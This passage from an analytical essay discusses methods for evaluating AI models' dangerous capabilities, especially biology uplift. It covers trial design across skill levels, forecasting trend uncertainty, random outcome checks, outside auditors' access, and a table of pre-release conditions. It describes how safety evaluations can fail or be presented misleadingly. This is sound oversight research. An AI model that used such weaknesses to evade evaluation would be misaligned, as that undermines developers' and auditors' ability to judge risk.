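A trial's average can hide a large effect on the people who matter most. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 6% and trained biologists' from 30% to 60%. In a trial with nine novices for every biologist, the overall rate would rise from 7.5% to 11.4%, an uplift of about 1.5 times. The biologists' rate would double, rising by 30 percentage points compared with 3.9 overall.

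Researchers can correct for this by estimating uplift separately for each skill level, but only if the trial includes enough people at each level. Active Site's trial included only beginners, so its results can't be reweighted to represent trained biologists. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to vary participants' practice with the model, the tools used with it and its specialised training. They would test the model alone as well, to show how much of its ability people fail to use.

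Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer description to statistical tests partly on the grounds that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from uplift studies. Description is a good way to judge whether participants work as an attacker would. But a company with a numerical threshold, like the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic used for Opus 4, needs a number that description can't provide.

For forecasts, uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast relative to the data. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to $n$ evenly spaced models whose results scatter around it by $\sigma$ doublings. If the forecast reaches ahead by a fraction $f$ of the period the data cover, the standard error of the line at that date is roughly

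$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1 + 12\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+f\right)^2}$$

With a year of data on 12 models that typically scatter around the trend by a factor of 1.5, a forecast three months ahead is uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 either way at the 95% level. That factor rises to 3.4 a year ahead and 7.4 two years ahead. These figures assume that the trend doesn't change.

A forecaster can test a trend by hiding the latest data and trying to predict them. But a long record doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. METR's original trend covered about six years, yet its forecast was too low after 13 months. The relevant data are those from the period in which the current rate has held. In late 2026 the faster trend is about two years old, so a forecast for 2030 extends it by well over its own length. The four-month forecasts from Opus 4.5 depended much less on which doubling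 time was right.

### Outsiders who can see the outcomes

A developer can have good data and still describe it misleadingly. Anthropic privately estimated its research speed-up at just below a factor of two, but did not include that estimate in its public report. METR learned of it only because Anthropic gave it access.

Acting on test scores also makes it harder to check whether they predict outcomes. Schultzberg points out that when a company approves changes on test scores alone, it no longer sees the outcomes of those changes. The scores could then stop predicting outcomes without anyone noticing. Similarly, if AI developers ran uplift trials only on models with worrying scores, they would not find out whether low-scoring models were as safe as they seemed. Schultzberg proposes measuring outcomes for a random sample of approved cases.

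Random checks would be slow to catch dangerous models in biology. Suppose developers clear ten models a year and run a full trial on one of them, chosen at random. If two of every ten were dangerous, each year's trial would have a 20% chance of including one. If the trials could detect the danger, the chance of finding at least one dangerous model over five years would be 67%.

Outsiders also need access to test details that could help an attacker. SecureBio notes that the most realistic biology tests may have to stay private, and suggests sharing them confidentially with auditors. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to keep a secure register where researchers record their plans before a study begins, which would make it harder to hide an unwelcome result. Kapoor and colleagues say developers should give outside testers access to models before release, and legal protection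 for tests that would otherwise break the developers' terms of service.

### What developers can do before release

The table shows which conditions a developer can meet before releasing a model.

| Condition | Possible before release? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy has predicted the outcome | Only if trials of earlier models have validated it | Millions of dollars for each large trial |
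| Performance has levelled off | Often, though very long tasks may be too expensive | About $10 for each of AISI's runs at 50 million tokens, but about $20,000 for a project in which Anthropic's agents built a C compiler |
| The test is neither saturated nor at its floor | Yes, if a suitable test exists | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop a new one |
| Participants resemble attackers | Partly, in small trials or trials of an earlier model | Recruiting skilled people and giving them weeks or months |
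| The forecast is short | Yes | Frequent updates and less advance warning |
| Outsiders can see the outcomes | Yes for existing data, if the developer agrees | Reviewers' time (eleven weeks for METR at Anthropic) and the risk of leaks |

Budget checks and a suitable range of difficulty are the easiest conditions to arrange, but they establish only what the model can do on the test. Validating a proxy requires outcome data, so a developer has to start trials early and use their results to interpret later models' scores.

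A commenter on SecureBio's post notes that a positive result is easier to apply to later models than a null one. If a model gives people substantial uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too, and the developer can concentrate on whether its safeguards work. The successor to a model that showed no uplift in a trial may still provide some, so the developer needs a validated proxy or another trial to rule it out.
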